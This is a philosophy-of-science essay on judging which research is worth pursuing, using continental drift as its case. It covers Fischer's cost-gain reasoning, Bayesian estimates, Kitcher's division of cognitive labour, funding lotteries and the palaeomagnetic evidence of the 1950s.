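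Costs also depend on how much proof other scientists demand. *On "The Economy of Research"* (2018) includes the standards for acceptance among the things a scientist has to estimate when choosing a hypothesis. Longwell wanted to test drift with exceptional severity, which raised the cost of getting the theory accepted but not the cost of a first test.

### What a project can return

In Fischer's formula, a project's pursuitworthiness is its expected epistemic gain minus its cost. The expected gain is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The outcomes include rejecting the hypothesis and failing to reach a decision, so a project can be worth something even if the hypothesis is false.

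In the ideal case, researchers gain a great deal whatever the result. Physicists call an argument for this a no-lose theorem. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the search for the Higgs boson as an example. Before physicists discovered the particle in 2012, they could argue that they would learn something important from their collision experiments whether they found it or ruled it out.

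No project on drift was that safe, but du Toit's came fairly close. If the rocks of South America had not matched those of South Africa, he would still have gained evidence against Wegener and a better knowledge of South American geology.

Fischer separates the probability that an experiment's target exists from the experiment's ability to detect it if it does. The longitude campaign of 1925 to 1933, for example, had little ability to detect slow drift, however probable drift was. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (2026), he counts signal clarity, precision and simplicity among the qualities that make an experiment worth doing. The new magnetometers of the early 1950s made drift a better bet by giving physicists a clearer signal.

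Fischer acknowledges that the formula has limits. Knowledge and money have no common unit, and nobody can list every outcome of basic research in advance. A committee in 1930, for example, could not have assigned a probability to finding magnetic stripes on the sea floor. But people can often compare projects without exact figures. If two projects have about the same expected gain and one costs half as much, the cheaper one is the better choice.

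The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can judge even a proposal's chances of success. As Fischer reports, Shaw reviews studies that compare referees' scores with the later success of papers and proposals, and concludes that people can predict success to some degree up to five years ahead but no further. For research without a practical deadline, he thinks that we may as well treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, since a field that waits too long may lose the people who know how to do the work. Shaw's conclusion also seems too strong because, even if two proposals had the same chance of success, a funder could still prefer the cheaper one, or the one that would matter more if it worked.

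Weighing costs and gains also helps in judging theories that few people are working on, for which Laudan's rate of progress is a poor guide. Duerr and Fischer point out that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. A physicist in 1940 who looked only at recent progress would have avoided it, although progress was slow partly because so few physicists were studying it.

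### The virtue-economic account

Duerr and Fischer specify the gains and costs in one way, with their virtue-economic account of pursuitworthiness. Their list of virtues, or qualities that scientists value in theories, comes largely from Kuhn. It includes agreement with evidence, explanatory power, the ability to connect separate phenomena, consistency, fit with other knowledge, simplicity, and fertility, meaning the capacity to suggest further work. A theory is more promising if it has, or can reasonably be expected to acquire, more of these virtues, and if it is likely to have them more fully.

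This resembles Šešelja and Straßer's potential coherence, but it covers more. Philosophers disagree about whether simple theories are more likely to be true, but hardly anyone denies that they are easier to work with. Duerr and Fischer also count benefits that a theory produces along the way, such as better methods of measurement or calculation. They can therefore explain why scientists study models they know to be false, like Thomas Schelling's grossly simplified model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. People learn from such a model even though no amount of development would make it an acceptable description of a city.

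They count mental effort as a cost, but not money. A theory that fits established science takes less effort to develop because researchers can borrow existing results. A clear plan of work and a useful analogy also save effort. Fischer takes the point about analogies from the philosopher Rune Nyrup, who argues that they let scientists apply a way of modelling they already understand to a new field. Holmes's currents are a good example. Lord Rayleigh had worked out in 1916 when a layer of fluid heated from below begins to circulate, and Jeffreys himself extended the result ten years later. A physicist who wanted to study convection in the mantle could start from their mathematics.

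Duerr and Fischer also count the benefits a researcher gives up by neglecting other ideas. Taking up drift would have required an American geodesist to give up much more than a field geologist in Cape Town. The geodesist would have had to abandon Pratt's version of isostasy, whereas the geologist could have kept nearly all her methods.

Some virtues affect both how attractive a theory is and how much work it takes to pursue. Simplicity, as Duerr and Fischer acknowledge, is attractive in a finished theory and also saves labour. Drift's conflict with physics likewise made the theory less attractive and harder to develop. Both drawbacks were real, but a careless evaluator could easily count the same fault twice.

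They imagine an ideal scientist doing the evaluation, one who has access to all the relevant knowledge of the day, cares only about the aims of science, and reasons perfectly. Nobody is like this, so they say we should trust actual evaluators to the extent that they come close to this ideal. A good evaluator must be expert, honest, open-minded and impartial.

Even a good evaluator has no formula for weighing simplicity against explanatory power. Duerr and Fischer ask her to list the virtues with their relative weights, in what they call a virtue matrix, and to compare it with the theories she considers outstanding achievements and with her general views about science. If she gives simplicity the greatest weight but most admires a complicated theory, she has to revise the weight or her opinion of the theory. She keeps adjusting until the matrix, her judgements of theories and her general views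 agree, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Then she applies the weights to the new idea.

This procedure rules out improvised standards but does not guarantee agreement. Suppose one geologist in 1930 most admires Hayford and Bowie's gravity predictions and gives most weight to precision and fit with accepted physics. Another most admires Darwin for tracing many different facts to common descent and gives most weight to connecting separate phenomena. The first geologist rates drift poorly and the second rates it highly, and both may have reached equilibrium honestly. Duerr and Fischer accept that rational people can disagree in this way, but they expect most evaluators to converge because most will admire the same achievements. The American and South African responses to drift suggest that communities with different local successes may not converge.

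The account can still contradict the usual view. Duerr and Fischer cite J. Brian Pitts, who argues that a rival to general relativity was the better theory to pursue until the late 1910s, given moderate weight on simplicity and on keeping accepted ideas. General relativity's eventual success does not refute this verdict, because a theory can be a good bet at the time and still fail later.

### Duties and prohibitions

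Some objections to research do not look much like costs. DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, start from how people criticise research. They treat pursuit as a practice of asking and answering questions, governed by norms. As Fischer sets out their view, some scientists with the right capability should pursue a question if it has a certain feature, and no scientist should pursue it if it has a certain fault. For example, some capable scientists should work on a vaccine for a dangerous epidemic, but none should run an experiment that would make animals suffer needlessly.

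An obligation on "some scientists" to pursue a question fits drift rather well. One might say that when strong evidence in one field conflicts with accepted theory in another, somebody able to investigate the conflict should do so. Evidence of past ice in India conflicted in this way with Jeffreys's stiff mantle. The profession would have been at fault if nobody had investigated, though no particular geologist had a duty to do so. Berry's remark that it was futile to discuss the Earth's interior without more facts could serve as a prohibition on pursuing questions that nobody has the means to answer.

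These two norms conflict, and DiMarco and Khalifa allow one to override the other. Duerr and Fischer object that their model does not explain how to decide which should prevail, or how to choose between several permitted projects. This gap is serious because most research has something in its favour and something against it. They also think that capability is only one part of cost. A question that nobody can yet answer may still be worth pursuing if people can easily acquire the skills, which would have been a fair answer to Berry.

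Still, DiMarco and Khalifa capture a point that a calculation of gains can miss: a funder should not approve cruelty merely because a large enough discovery might outweigh it. This hardly matters for drift, because comparing rocks harmed nobody, and geologists could reasonably have weighed gains against costs.

### A probability for drift in the 1930s

To place such a bet, a geologist needed some idea of how likely drift was. Fano and Macchia estimate this with Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability using evidence. They start with a prior, the probability of drift before considering the evidence. For each piece of evidence, they then ask how probable it would be if drift were true and if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures how strongly the evidence favours drift.

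| Evidence | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Shared fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks and mountain belts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| American data that fit Pratt's isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4/9 |

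Fano and Macchia give the coastlines a weaker ratio because the fit might have been chance. They leave out the origin of mountains, where they think drift's advantage was unclear. They set the prior at 0.1 because drift was highly speculative. They then halve it to 0.05 to allow for geologists' worries about uniformitarianism and a general human preference for a static world.

The ratios multiply to 81. A prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence raises the odds to 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift in the 1930s and that it was at least rational to pursue it.

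This method makes every judgement visible, so a reader can change one and see what happens. The recalculations below are not Fano and Macchia's.

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In particular, if drift is false, finding one of them should not make another more likely. Fano and Macchia say that the climate and fossil evidence are different enough in kind, but their climate evidence includes fossils typical of cold places in regions that are now temperate. If the climate and fossil evidence count as one item with a ratio of 9, the total falls from 81 to 9 and the probability to 0.32. Adding the matching rocks to the same item would reduce the total to 1 and leave the probability at its starting value of 0.05. That would discount the evidence too much, but the result depends heavily on treating three related observations as separate.

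The three figures of 0.1 are also low. They imply that each kind of evidence would be very surprising without drift, but many geologists accepted land bridges, which explained the fossils fairly well. If rival explanations raise all three figures to 0.3, the probability of drift is 0.14. Raising all three is generous to the fixists, who had no good explanation for the ice in India.

Fano and Macchia say that small changes to the prior make little difference. That is true if the prior goes back up to 0.1, which gives a posterior of 0.90. But they assign no number to the mechanism problem, because Holmes had proposed a possible cause. A geologist who trusted Jeffreys about the mantle might have started with a much lower prior, and a prior of 0.01 gives a posterior of 0.45.

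One correction favours drift. If drift was slow, a lack of direct evidence was to be expected, and raising the probability of that lack from 0.1 to 0.9 gives drift a probability of 0.97. The figure of 0.1 makes better sense for Wegener's claim that Greenland was moving fast, but then the estimate applies to his version of drift rather than to drift in general.

Reasonable choices of numbers therefore make drift anything from improbable to nearly certain, and people choosing them today already know that the continents move. So we can't use the estimate to determine what a geologist should have believed, but it does show that disagreement about a few judgements, such as how well land bridges explained the fossils, was enough to produce opposite conclusions.

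### What a project on drift had to return

Fano and Macchia conclude that drift was worth pursuing because its probability was high, but they do not consider cost or value. If those are included, uncertainty about the probability may matter much less.

Consider a project, such as a year spent comparing rocks on two continents, with a full cost of 1 unit. Suppose that if drift is true, the project has a one in ten chance of producing an important advance, worth 100 units, and that the maps and specimens are worth half a unit whatever happens. The expected return in units is then (probability of drift × 0.1 × 100) + 0.5. These values are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

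| Assumption about the evidence | Probability of drift | Expected return on a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fano and Macchia's figures | 0.81 | 8.6 |
| Prior of 0.01 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Climate and fossils count as one item | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Rivals explain the evidence better | 0.14 | 1.9 |

The project repays its cost in all four cases, including three in which drift is more likely false than true. It breaks even when the probability of drift is 0.05. So a geologist could have thought drift improbable and still recommended the voyage, and two geologists who disagreed about whether to believe the theory could have agreed to pay for it.

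Less favourable assumptions change the answer. Someone who starts from a prior of 0.01 and thinks the rivals explain the evidence better gets a probability of 0.03 and a return of 0.8, which is a loss. If the advance is worth 20 units instead of 100, the project breaks even only at a probability of 0.25, and the case with stronger rivals falls below that. The threshold is also 0.25 if the advance is worth 100 but the geologist's ordinary work would return 2.5 units more than the rock collecting yields anyway, so a palaeontologist with excellent material in Kansas might be right to stay there.

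The value of the advance is the hardest number to defend. It should include only what this project adds, and the evidence that revived drift in the 1950s came from instruments and methods that physicists might have developed anyway. If so, success in 1930 would have given geologists the right theory a few decades sooner at most. That could still be very valuable, since they spent those decades interpreting mountains and fossils within the wrong framework.

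Treating pursuit as a bet does not justify every fantastic theory whose supporters promise a large reward, because a larger reward does not make a project more likely to produce a result. The man with the lead could promise a fortune, but his claim was far less probable than drift, even on the lowest estimate for drift, so Peirce could turn him away without denying that gold is valuable.

The return also falls as more people take up the same work. Once du Toit had examined the rocks in Brazil and Argentina, another geologist who followed his route would probably have learned much less, at about the same cost.

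## The case for spreading effort across a research community

How much a geologist could add by following du Toit's route depended on how many others had already followed it. A geologist planning her own year has to take that number as given, but a profession can try to change it, and so can a foundation that funds much of its work. They can ask whether somebody should work on drift even if most geologists should not.

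### Kitcher's philosopher-monarch

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a way to answer this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He begins with a fable about chemists in the 1780s, who had two theories of burning. The older theory held that a burning substance gives off something called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier's held that it combines with oxygen. Suppose an experiment lowered the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch theories as soon as they heard the result, although the evidence had hardly changed. Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who can assign scientists as she likes and wants the community to reach the truth. She would keep people working on both theories for a good while longer.

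Kitcher argues that the distinction between acceptance and pursuit does not solve this problem, even though chemists could all believe one theory while some of them worked on the other. A scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself, he says, should also work on the theory most likely to be true, because work on a false theory will probably lead her to more falsehoods. On his view, she has a reason to work on the weaker theory only once she considers what her colleagues are doing and cares whether the community succeeds. That seems too strong, since du Toit's voyage would have taught him something even if he had been the only geologist alive. But Kitcher is right that some reasons for taking up a theory exist only because other people have neglected it.

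Drift is one of his own examples. He grants that in the 1920s and 1930s the geophysical arguments against Wegener looked rigorous, but he still thinks it was better for a few geologists, above all du Toit, to keep developing the theory than for nobody to do so. He argues that if drift and its rivals were equally reasonable, the profession should have divided itself much more evenly, but that if the geophysics really did make drift implausible, the actual division looks better and du Toit seems to have chosen irrationally. Du Toit accepted drift, so we can't excuse his choice by saying that he only pursued it. Still, his colleagues could benefit from his work whether or not they thought his beliefs were justified.

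### Ten researchers and two theories

Kitcher's mathematics is simplest for a community choosing between two methods of solving a problem, but one can apply it to theories too. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Ten researchers have to choose between two theories, exactly one of which is true, and they all give the favourite a probability of 95 per cent. If *n* people work on the true theory, they establish it with probability 1 − e^(−n/2). One person has a 39 per cent chance, two have 63 per cent and five have 92 per cent, so each extra person adds less than the one before. People who work on the false theory establish nothing. With *n* researchers on the favourite, the community's chance of establishing the truth is

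0.95 × (1 − e^(−n/2)) + 0.05 × (1 − e^(−(10−n)/2)).

| Researchers on the favourite | Researchers on the rival | Chance of establishing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.944 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.959 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.918 |

The best split is eight people on the favourite and two on the rival, even though everyone thinks the rival is almost certainly false. A tenth person on the favourite adds only 0.4 percentage points to the community's chances, because nine people can already achieve nearly all that work on it can, whereas she would add two points as the first person on the rival.

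In Kitcher's general formula, the best number of people to put on the favourite is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where *N* is the number of people available, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prospects of the favourite and the rival, and *k* measures how quickly each responds to extra workers. In the example this comes to 7.94, which rounds to eight. Because only whole researchers can be assigned, it is worth sending one to the rival as long as its probability is above about 1.1 per cent.

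The estimates of drift's probability in the last section ranged from a few per cent to well over half, depending on how one treated the evidence. In a community like this one, somebody who gave drift a probability of 3 per cent would assign two of its ten members to it. At 14 per cent they would assign three, and at 45 per cent, five. People who disagree a great deal about how probable drift is would therefore still agree that somebody should work on it.

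The result depends on several assumptions. One is that everyone knows the odds and agrees about them, which was plainly not true of drift. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation, like the exact probabilities philosophers assign to theories. Scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using one method, and he replaces it with a number. He also assumes that researchers can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds one. Geologists could not, and they argued for decades over whether the rocks of Brazil matched those of Africa.

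Diminishing returns matter even more. Kitcher also considers work that achieves little until a critical mass of people has taken it up, for instance because they need one another's measurements. If a small part of the workforce can realise a theory's full potential, the community should still divide. But if that takes the entire workforce, everybody should work on the favourite, since those sent to the rival would be too few to make progress and their absence would hold the favourite back. Diminishing returns fairly describe du Toit's part of the work, since he could compare strata more or less alone, but a programme to measure the strength of mantle rock would have needed laboratories.

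For an unlikely theory in a large profession, the calculation supports a small group of researchers, not a large share of them. With a thousand researchers instead of ten, the formula puts 503 on the favourite and 497 on the rival, which is absurd advice about a theory with a 5 per cent chance of being true. The split is this even because both groups have far more people than they can use. Twenty people would achieve practically everything that work on the rival can achieve, and the other 477 would make no visible difference on either theory. In reality they could do something useful in another field. Kitcher notes that he has held the size of the workforce fixed and that a fuller account would also divide people between fields.

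Kitcher's separate calculation for theories gives less support to pursuing improbable ones. He supposes that the community gains some amount if everyone works on the true theory and loses the same amount if everyone works on the false one. Dividing the workforce can settle the dispute, but the gain is smaller because fewer people have been developing the winning theory. Suppose the smaller gain is 80 per cent of the full one, and a true theory that gets a proper trial has a 90 per cent chance of overcoming its anomalies. Then the community should divide only if the weaker theory has a probability above 14 per cent. Kitcher meant this calculation for theories with almost equal support, and one can question his choice of values, since the loss from everyone working on the false theory may be far larger than the gain from everyone working on the true one. Even so, drift's supporters can't cite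 him for the claim that every theory should have some scientists working on it.

### Ambition and differing standards

Nobody assigns geologists to theories, so something else must lead them to work on different ones. Kitcher's best-known suggestion is that ambition can do this. Suppose scientists care only about winning a prize for the answer, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A scientist using a popular method shares her chance with many others, so she may do better with a less promising method that fewer people use. High-minded scientists who each chose the most promising method would all work on the same one, but under some conditions self-interested scientists divide themselves among methods almost as well as a central planner would divide them.

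This works in the ten-researcher example if the odds are close. At 60 to 40, prize-seekers split six to four, which gives the community a 0.916 chance of establishing the truth, compared with 0.918 for the best possible split and 0.596 if all ten work on the favourite. At 95 to 5 it fails. If all ten work on the favourite, each has about a 9 per cent chance of the prize, and anyone who switched to the rival alone would have 2 per cent. Nobody switches until the rival's probability reaches about 20 per cent, although the community would benefit from one researcher switching at anything above 1.1 per cent. Ambition is therefore least useful for theories that most of the profession considers very unlikely, as it once did drift.

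Even the favourable cases may be fragile. *Division of Cognitive Labor* summarises work by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, who found that Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens behave qualitatively differently when two key assumptions are weakened slightly. The assumptions are that scientists know what everyone else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed, neither of which a geologist in Kansas in 1930 knew very well.

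Kitcher mentions other motives that might help, such as perseverance, national loyalty and personal investment in an idea. For drift, the most important was probably that a few people rated the theory more highly than their colleagues did. Larry Laudan and the historian Rachel Laudan develop a version of this explanation in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method* (1989). They reject the common view that all scientists in a field judge theories by the same standards. If they did, the Laudans argue, we could not explain why scientists disagree or why anyone takes up a new theory while the old one still looks better.

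If scientists judge theories by different standards, a new theory can appeal to some of them long before it appeals to most. Geologists who cared most about connecting separate facts could take up drift in the 1920s while their colleagues waited. They didn't have to sacrifice themselves for the community or want a prize. The profession later reaches consensus if one theory comes to do better than its rivals by every standard in use, even though its members may never agree on how to judge theories.

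Differing standards fit the drift record better than Kitcher's egoists do, because du Toit and Holmes worked on drift for reasons they thought good. But differing standards don't ensure that enough people will disagree. On Oreskes's account, American geologists shared a method, a model of isostasy and a principle for reading the past, all of which counted against drift. Differences in standards among them produced very little work on the theory. Most of the people who took it up lived in Europe and the southern hemisphere, where geologists had trained on different rocks.

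### How long a minority has to last

A community may start out divided and then agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the history of stomach ulcers to show how this can happen without anyone behaving badly. Doctors had suggested as early as 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and for decades they investigated that idea alongside the theory that excess acid caused them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined tissue from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that the bacteria others had seen were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the idea. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the ulcer bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 using a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall then had to persuade researchers who had trusted Palmer's result for 25 years.

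Zollman simulated the problem with scientists who choose between two methods, one of which works 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In each round, every scientist runs a thousand trials of the method she thinks is better, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem and chooses again. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method.

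He arranged the scientists in different networks, including a ring, where each hears only from two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. The scientists in the ring found the better method more often. In the complete network, an unlucky run of results for the better method reaches everybody at once, and they all abandon it. Nobody then produces the evidence that would show the mistake. In the ring, unlucky results spread slowly, and somebody is usually still using the better method when its results improve.

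Stubbornness can also keep scientists from settling on one approach too early. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong initial beliefs, the complete network performed best, because they no longer gave up on an approach after one bad run and could use all the information they received. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups never reached agreement. Zollman concludes that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a range of approaches that lasts long enough for a fair comparison and then disappears.

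*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines Zollman's claim that fewer connections can help a research community, and finds that the benefit appears mainly in simulations where the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data per round, or two nearly equal methods. A real community seldom knows whether it meets these conditions, so it would be rash to advise geologists to communicate less. The value of transient diversity seems more robust. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions, from noisy communication to habit, work by increasing this diversity.

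Other modellers doubt that simulations have shown even this much. Weisberg and Muldoon modelled research as the exploration of an unknown landscape whose hills are important results, and argued that a field benefits from mavericks who avoid ground that others have covered. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in that argument. They showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and deny that Weisberg and Muldoon established any epistemic reason for dividing the work.

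The history of drift matches Zollman's simulation only in part. Work on drift did shrink in the 1930s, and with few people comparing southern rocks, new evidence of that kind was unlikely. Poor connections between researchers may also have helped preserve the theory, since a South African geologist saw her own strata every day but only read about Bowie's gravity measurements. In the simulation, however, a method that nobody uses produces no data. Runcorn's group measured the magnetism of old rocks while still assuming that continents stay in place, so evidence about drift could come from people who weren't pursuing it. The more often that happens in a field, the less the field loses by abandoning a minority theory.

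### Solomon and Oreskes on dissent

The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further than Kitcher and treats disagreement as normal in healthy science. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argues that a community should form a consensus only in "the extreme case that one theory has all the empirical successes". Until then, each theory has successes that the others lack, and people should keep working on more than one. She also wants funding agencies to support dissenters, whom she regards as underprivileged. By this standard, geologists would have been wrong to unite against drift in 1930, since no fixist theory explained the southern ice. Solomon thinks they were right to unite behind plate tectonics in the 1960s, because by then it had all the successes.

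Oreskes disputes the history in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), arguing that plate tectonics had many of the empirical successes in the 1960s but not all of them, and that arguably no theory has ever met Solomon's standard of having them all. Wesloh's seminar slides on the exchange, also titled *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, list the strength and structure of the Earth's interior and some puzzlingly persistent features of continents among the remaining anomalies. Wesloh also points out that Solomon took a more moderate position in 1994, asking only that the chosen theory have greater empirical success than its rivals. That position is easier to defend, but it gives much less guidance on when to stop funding the losing side.

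Oreskes's second objection is that dissenters sometimes have money and power. In recent decades, interested parties have used dissent as a political tool against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer and that human activity is warming the planet. A funder who rewarded people simply for disagreeing would be funding some of this dissent.

Solomon replied the same year that she values only scientifically productive dissent, which develops empirical successes that other theories don't have. This excludes a lobbyist who merely repeats that the matter is uncertain, but it would include du Toit if the agreement he found between the rocks of two continents counts as a success for drift. But Wesloh asks how to recognise productive dissent except in hindsight, and a funder has to decide before the dissenter has produced anything.

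Programmatic character, or having a plan for the unsolved problems, helps somewhat in telling serious dissenters from people who only want to delay a conclusion. Du Toit could say which formations he would visit and what he expected to find there, and Holmes could say what physicists needed to measure. People who only want delay usually have less to say about what would settle the question. This test can fail, since tobacco companies also paid for real laboratory work on other causes of cancer. A funder would have to look at both the proposal and who gains from the dispute.

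### Feyerabend, Shaw and the limits of prediction

Every argument so far for dividing the work requires somebody to judge which theories deserve a share. Paul Feyerabend doubted that anyone can, since only the research itself shows how a theory will perform. Fischer describes the resulting dilemma: scientists who take up a new theory seem to have nothing but hope to go on, while those who refuse seem to be acting on the mere superstition that it wouldn't have been worth the effort. Feyerabend drew the radical conclusion that a plurality of theories is not a preliminary stage that will one day give way to the single true one.

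Jamie Shaw has turned this into an argument about funding. He objects that Kitcher and others who model the allocation of research assume that we can predict the content of future science, at least roughly. Reviewers judge a proposal against the theories, methods and norms accepted in their own day, so their judgement is reliable only if the relevant ones do not change. Shaw cites the philosopher Derek Turner, who had claimed that we would never know the colours of dinosaurs. Palaeontologists then found that some fossils preserve traces of melanosomes, the tiny structures that carry pigment, which removed the grounds for his prediction. Similarly, a reviewer in 1930 who trusted Jeffreys on the stiffness of the mantle would have had a good reason to score drift badly, but that reason did not last.

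Shaw also cites studies of how well reviewers perform. Many measure only whether reviewers agree with one another, after allowing for chance. Two people who each accept half of all proposals by tossing a coin will agree half the time, so agreement on 60 per cent is not impressive. Researchers have repeatedly found that reviewers agree poorly on innovative proposals. Novelty also adds little to an application's score. In analyses of 32,546 applications to the National Institutes of Health in the United States, it contributed 1.4 points, against 6.7 for significance.

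But as Shaw points out, agreement among reviewers doesn't show whether they were right. A panel of convinced fixists would have agreed almost perfectly about drift. The evidence for Shaw's five-year limit on prediction is more useful. It comes from a few dozen predictive validity studies, which usually measure a project's success by how often other scientists cited the work. Analysts have to correct for large differences in citation rates between fields and for the extra citations that funded projects attract.

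Shaw thinks reviewers should still rank proposals in urgent science, where a practical or moral need sets a deadline, as with a vaccine during an epidemic. He applies his equivalence principle, that all proposals may be treated as equally promising, only to what he calls luxury science. His example is an experimental test of Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes are predicted to give off.

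The studies support something weaker than the equivalence principle. Citations are a rough measure of success, since critical citations count as much as approving ones. Reviewers have also usually rejected the worst proposals before anyone starts counting, so only the close cases remain and the scores look less informative than they were. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog post that draws on an earlier review of this research, reports that peer review predicts future impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Even reviewers who are only slightly better than chance over twenty years give a funder some reason to prefer one proposal to another. Five years was far too short to judge drift. A committee that funded du Toit in 1923 and counted the results in 1928 would have found that he had published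 a monograph but had not convinced the profession.

Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, which challenges the division between urgent and luxury science itself. Shaw attributes the wish for early results in luxury science to career motives such as prestige and promotion, but Fischer points out that these motives affect what the community will ever know. If a project takes so long that nobody can build a career on it, people stop joining, and its results may never arrive. Particle physicists, for example, worry that without a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the next generation might have no experiments to train on.

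Fischer grants that basic research is harder to predict, but for a different reason. When people can say clearly what they need, they can break a project into steps and check each one. In basic research, an unexpected result halfway through often changes the plan. This distinction seems better than one based on deadlines, because it allows for degrees. Whether continents move was an open-ended question, but whether two particular formations match was specific enough that a reviewer could judge a proposal to answer it without predicting the next forty years of geology.

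### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad, a funder might draw lots instead. Lambros Roumbanis argues for this in *Peer Review or Lottery?* (2019), on the grounds that judging novelty in advance is fundamentally uncertain and that chance and bias already affect the results of peer review. A lottery isn't biased against unpopular theories, and it can save some of the enormous amount of time scientists spend reviewing.

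Several funders have used random selection to award grants for novel ideas. Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, describes three such schemes: the Explorer Grants that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and, from 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants and the Seed Projects of another New Zealand programme. None of them relies on chance alone. Shaw (2023), in *Peer review in funding-by-lottery*, stresses that funding lotteries vary and that peer review still has a role in them. The Volkswagen Foundation, for example, had reviewers choose 15 to 20 proposals out of more than 300 and put the others into a draw. For luxury science, Shaw would go further and leave the choice entirely to chance after a basic check that proposals are relevant and feasible.

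The evidence that lotteries produce better research comes mostly from simulations. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin cites models in which adding a random element does better than relying on expert judgement alone. At the end of 2019, supporters were still calling for funders to join a proper trial. A lottery makes it easy to test what difference a grant makes, because winners and losers in the draw differ only by luck and a funder can follow both groups. Testing whether lotteries choose better than reviewers would take a different trial, in which a funder sends some applications to a draw and similar ones to a panel, then waits well beyond five years.

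Suppose that two of a hundred applications to a foundation in 1935 had proposed work on drift. A panel of fixists might have rejected both, whereas a lottery would have given them the same chance as the rest, so over the years about one grant in fifty would have gone to drift. But a lottery would have given the first project on a neglected question no better chance than the thirtieth survey of well-mapped strata, even though the first project is worth more, and Kitcher's calculation depends on that difference. It would also have funded only people who applied. If American geologists thought drift too disreputable to propose, a foundation that wanted it examined would have had to ask someone to do the work.

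## What solved drift's problems, and how much one success can prove

Some of the people who worked on drift helped to prove it, but much of the decisive evidence came from people who were studying the Earth's magnetic field, or mapping the sea floor for reasons that had nothing to do with moving continents. If that evidence would have turned up without any work on drift, a foundation that refused to support drift in 1930 gave up less than it seems.

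### Polar paths, 1951 to 1960

Drift's revival began with the magnetism of old rocks. Averaged over thousands of years, the Earth's magnetic field is close to that of a bar magnet lined up with its axis, so the angle *I* between the field and the horizontal depends on the latitude *λ*, with tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles.

Most rocks are too weakly magnetised for ordinary instruments to measure. In the late 1940s the British physicist Patrick Blackett built a far more sensitive magnetometer to test his theory that every massive rotating body produces a magnetic field. He did not find the effect. But in 1951 Edward Irving, a recent geology graduate from Cambridge, showed that the instrument was well suited to measuring the magnetism of rocks (Creer and Irving, *Testing Continental Drift*, 2013).

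Irving planned a test of drift that same year. Köppen and Wegener's maps of 1924 implied that India had moved about 49 degrees northwards and turned about 30 degrees anticlockwise in the last 65 million years. The Indian Geological Survey sent him samples from seven places in the Deccan Traps, which are lavas of that age. Their magnetisation sloped at 56 degrees, which by the formula means they formed about 36 degrees south of the equator. They now lie about 19 degrees north, so India had moved some 55 degrees, or 6,000 kilometres, give or take 1,000. The samples also showed the predicted turn. In *The role of latitude in mobilism debates* (2005), Irving recalls that he was an inexperienced student and did not publish at once. He also recalls that the result convinced only him and the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had promoted the project.

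A more general test followed in 1954. One can calculate where the pole must have been from the magnetic direction preserved in a rock, if the rock has never moved. Kenneth Creer, a research student at Cambridge, had nine such poles from British rocks and found that they lay in order of age along a curve, which started in Arizona, crossed the Pacific to eastern Asia and ended at the present north pole. Either the pole or Britain had moved, and to decide which, he and his colleagues needed the curve for another continent, since all continents would give the same curve if they had kept their relative positions. *Polar wandering and continental drift* describes how the British results led at once to measurements in the Grand Canyon, to test whether a wandering pole could explain the British results on its own. Within two years the group knew that North America's curve lay to the west of Europe's,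 as it would if there had once been no Atlantic. By 1958 they had results from Australia and India that differed even more.

Irving also checked the method against ancient climates. The magnetism of European rocks placed northern Europe at low latitudes in the Permian period, 300 to 250 million years ago, which fitted the desert sandstones and salt beds found there. But if the continents had not moved, the same measurements would place central India and eastern Australia at low latitudes too, and both have glacial beds of that age. When he measured Australian rocks, he got a latitude of about 70 degrees south. The magnetic and glacial evidence agreed only if Australia and Europe had moved relative to each other.

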